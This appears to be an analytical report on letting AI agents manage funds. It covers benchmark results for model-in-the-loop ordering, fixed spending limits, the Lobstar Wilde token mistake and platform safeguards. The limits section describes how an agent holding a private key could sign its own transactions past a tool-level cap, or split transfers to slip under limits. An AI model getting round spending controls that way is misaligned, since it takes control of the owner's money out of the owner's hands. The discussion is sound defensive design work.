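| Some orders never arrive | 0.154 | 0.353 | 0.385 |

The rule did best when demand matched its assumptions, and the model sometimes mistook noise for a change in demand. The model did better when demand shifted in one direction or orders vanished, because it could work out what had happened. But it adjusted poorly to costs. As running out of stock became more expensive relative to storage, the rule ended between 47% and 60% of periods with spare stock, depending on the case, while the model stayed between 74% and 76%. A wallet agent that adjusted as poorly would keep about the same cushion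 whatever the fee and the interest rate.

The rule in these results was simple and could not detect lost orders, so they are weaker support for putting a model in the loop than they appear. *SabreAgent* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a better program for the same benchmark. It forecasts demand, simulates possible deliveries and makes no model calls while it runs. It scored 0.631, against 0.538 for the best published method. The researchers' own code reached 0.618 by itself. The rest came from a language model, which they used beforehand to draw seasonal curves from product descriptions and propose ordering rules. The final program used one of the model's 52 proposals. Preparation took 674 model calls, compared with 64,200 for a method that consults a model every week.

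They also put the same model back in the loop on 124 cases and let it adjust each order within limits. Results were clearly worse for real products with a four-week delay (by 0.030, with a standard error of 0.011) and somewhat better for real products whose orders could vanish (by 0.010, with a standard error of 0.005). The other four differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

SabreAgent weakens the case for a model in the loop but doesn't settle it. Its developers knew that orders could vanish and made two design choices after seeing some test results, whereas the models in the first study had to discover the losses themselves. The published methods also used different, fairly small models. The benchmark has no fee for placing an order, so it doesn't test the trade-off between fees and interest behind the Miller–Orr target.

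Another objection is that owners have several goals, and someone has to decide which matters most when the reserve is short, a bill is due and the floor is at risk. Code can hold a list of priorities, but ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, and nobody will think through each one. A model can at least read the bill and the owner's instructions together. Still, complexity doesn't automatically favour a model, since models in the BioBlue experiments that could control one quantity often lost control when they had to control two.

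Code can also correctly carry out a rule that has the wrong goal. Miller–Orr minimises fees and lost interest, but an owner who would lose a key supplier over one late payment cares more about paying on time. If the business doubles in size, a floor of 100 may be far too low, but the code will keep applying it. A model that reads the month's payments could flag this and propose a new floor, which the code would apply once the owner approves it.

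### Limits the model can't override

Whether a model makes all the transfers or only the unusual ones, ordinary code can refuse those that break a limit. For the wallet, with its trigger of 140 and target of 254, the limits might be:

| Limit | What still gets through |
|---|---|
| No transfer above 200 | Two transfers of 150 |
| No more than 300 sent in a day | 50 a day for a week |
| Only approved recipients | The wrong amount, or a second payment, to an approved recipient |
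| The reserve never falls below 100 | Anything that uses the other 400 |
| Human approval above 160 | Two transfers of 150, or a request that the owner approves without reading |

Together, these limits prevent the agent from taking more than 400 from the reserve, including fees. If the only approved recipient is the operating wallet and the agent makes a few large transfers, most of that money ends up in the operating wallet and isn't lost.

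The fees, though, can't be recovered. An agent that sends 1 USDC 200 times in a day stays within every limit in the table but spends another 200 USDC on fees. A limit of three transfers a day would prevent this, but it's easy to forget because the other limits all apply to amounts.

Each limit can also block a transfer the owner wants. If the operating wallet falls to 20, refilling it to 254 takes a transfer of 234, which is over the cap. The minimum reserve can also block a transfer needed to restore the floor. The code should report these refusals to the owner as exceptions, and the agent should not be able to bypass them by splitting the transfer.

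The code also has to run somewhere the agent can't change it. A cap inside the `transfer` tool won't stop an agent that can run other programs and read the wallet's private key, because that agent can sign its own transactions. The payment service, or a separate program that holds the key, should check the limits and record the spending in a single step, so that simultaneous calls can't together exceed them.

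Human approval is the most flexible limit, and there is some evidence that it helps. In a classroom experiment by Baek and colleagues, 69 participants played the stock game with different kinds of help. When they saw the model's recommendation and reasoning and then placed the order themselves, they scored 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the same system without a person. When the model placed the orders and people could only give it guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464. But these participants were paying attention to a game, while an owner who gets a request at 3 a.m. may approve it half asleep or not see it until morning. Blocking the transfer until the owner answers protects the money but may not protect the floor.

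Limits of this kind cannot make an agent act. An agent can leave the wallet at 82 for a week without breaking any of them, which is another reason to have fixed code do the routine top-up.

### Lobstar Wilde

On 22 February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger a few hundred dollars' worth of a cryptocurrency but instead sent its entire holding of about 52 million tokens. Nik Pash, who works at OpenAI, had built the agent on OpenClaw a few days earlier and given it a wallet with $50,000. Other people then created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent regularly bought small amounts of the token and sent them to people who begged for money on X. The man who received the 52 million tokens had asked for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus.

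In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Nik Pash (pashpashpash) traces the error to a crash. A tool name longer than 200 characters had got into the conversation, and the model's provider rejected every request that contained it. Compaction failed too, because it needs a working model call. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. The agent relearned its habit of giving money away, but not that it already had a large holding of tokens, a fact it had never written to a file. It bought about $300 worth of tokens and checked its balance only afterwards. It mistook the 52 million tokens it saw there for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

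A competing explanation, that the agent misplaced a decimal point, began as an outsider's guess, and Pash's account includes no such error. The agent did get a unit wrong in its own post, reproduced in ForkLog (2026), where it gave the intended gift as "four dollars" instead of 4 SOL. But a decimal error would have produced the wallet's exact balance only by coincidence, while Pash's explanation accounts for that amount directly.

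The account is only Pash's reading of his own agent's records. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* notes that traders wondered whether it was a publicity stunt. The attention brought in trading fees that pushed the wallet above $300,000 by the end of the weekend. Pash's explanation is more believable because it includes a specific and embarrassing software fault, but that doesn't rule out a stunt.

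Estimates of the loss also differ. The agent's post put it at $250,000, SolanaFloor at $441,000 and Pash at roughly $450,000. The recipient sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes for only around $40,000, probably because there weren't enough buyers at the quoted price.

A cap of $500 per transfer would have blocked the gift. At SolanaFloor's valuation, $320 should have bought about 38,000 tokens, so the agent sent more than a thousand times too much, and even a very loose cap would have caught the error. If the agent had then sent the maximum, it would have overspent by $180. Sending everything in $500 pieces would have taken about 880 transfers, which a daily limit would have stopped.

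The cap would have had to cover the token, though. Pash funded the wallet with SOL, and strangers added the token later. A limit on SOL alone would have let the whole transfer through, so the code should refuse to send any token for which it has no limit and no price. A list of approved recipients would also have prevented the error, but it would have blocked every other gift to a stranger.

An even better safeguard would have been a tool that takes an amount in dollars, buys the tokens and sends exactly the number on the purchase receipt. The agent would then not have had to work out the number of tokens from its balance. According to SolanaFloor, Pash had instructed the agent to make no mistakes, but that instruction did not prevent the error.

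### What the platforms promise

Finder, a consumer finance site, uses the case to introduce a comparison of five companies that let customers connect or create trading agents in 2026. It concludes that its advice about limits and approvals wouldn't have stopped Lobstar Wilde, because the agent didn't use any of those platforms and made its error before anyone could react. The first point is true, but the speed of the error is a reason to have a spending cap, which applies before the transfer and doesn't need a person to react.

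All five companies leave the risk of a bad investment decision with the customer. They differ more in the limits they describe:

| Platform | Limits in Finder's comparison |
|---|---|
| Robinhood | Separate account with its own funds, notification of each trade |
| Public | Customer approves each agent before it starts |
| SoFi (Composer) | Customer sets trading rules in advance and can test them on past data |
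| Coinbase for Agents | Separate sub-account, limits on capital, assets and trade size |
| Webull | Connects to the main account, with no separate sub-account described |

Finder relied on the companies' disclosures and doesn't report testing the limits. Coinbase's limits may have changed quickly. At launch, the company let customers choose between an isolated portfolio and their main account, and promised a maximum trade size and spending rules "soon".

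Robinhood publishes the most detail. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an outside agent can read all of a customer's accounts but trade only in the account dedicated to it. The tools listed in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* can place and cancel orders but not send money elsewhere, and a later guide by Finder confirms that agents can't transfer crypto. An agent on Robinhood therefore couldn't give assets away as Lobstar Wilde did, but it could put the whole dedicated account into one bad stock. The customer can let the agent trade without approval and assumes all the risk. Robinhood (2026) states that it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit outside agents.

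Switching an agent off may not undo what it has started. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covers employees testing the company's own agent, not the public, allows automated tasks to run as often as every minute. Pausing a task prevents new instructions but doesn't cancel orders Robinhood has already received. The agreement also warns testers that the approval setting might not work during the trial.

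The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) covers up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 in cash, when a US broker fails and assets are missing. It doesn't cover losses from a trade that an agent should not have made, according to Finder.

Some institutions keep agents away from payments altogether. *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk* (Pan, 2026) reports that Schwab blocks unauthorised agents that log in as customers and plans an MCP connection through which agents could read balances but not move money. Such an agent could warn the wallet's owner about a balance of 82 but not top it up. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned customers who give agents access to their accounts that "there's a liability transfer". The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) reports that Wells Fargo and Citi also hold customers responsible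 for an agent's mistakes.

A company's terms don't necessarily settle who is liable. Software has no legal personhood in the United States, so responsibility has to fall on a user, developer, platform or other legal party, according to a law firm's analysis summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, maintains that AI doesn't change a firm's duty to supervise, according to one of its executives in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. It is less clear whether that duty extends to trades by a customer's outside agent. A House of Representatives committee asked the Securities and Exchange Commission that question in June 2026, and Finder had found no public reply when it published its comparison.
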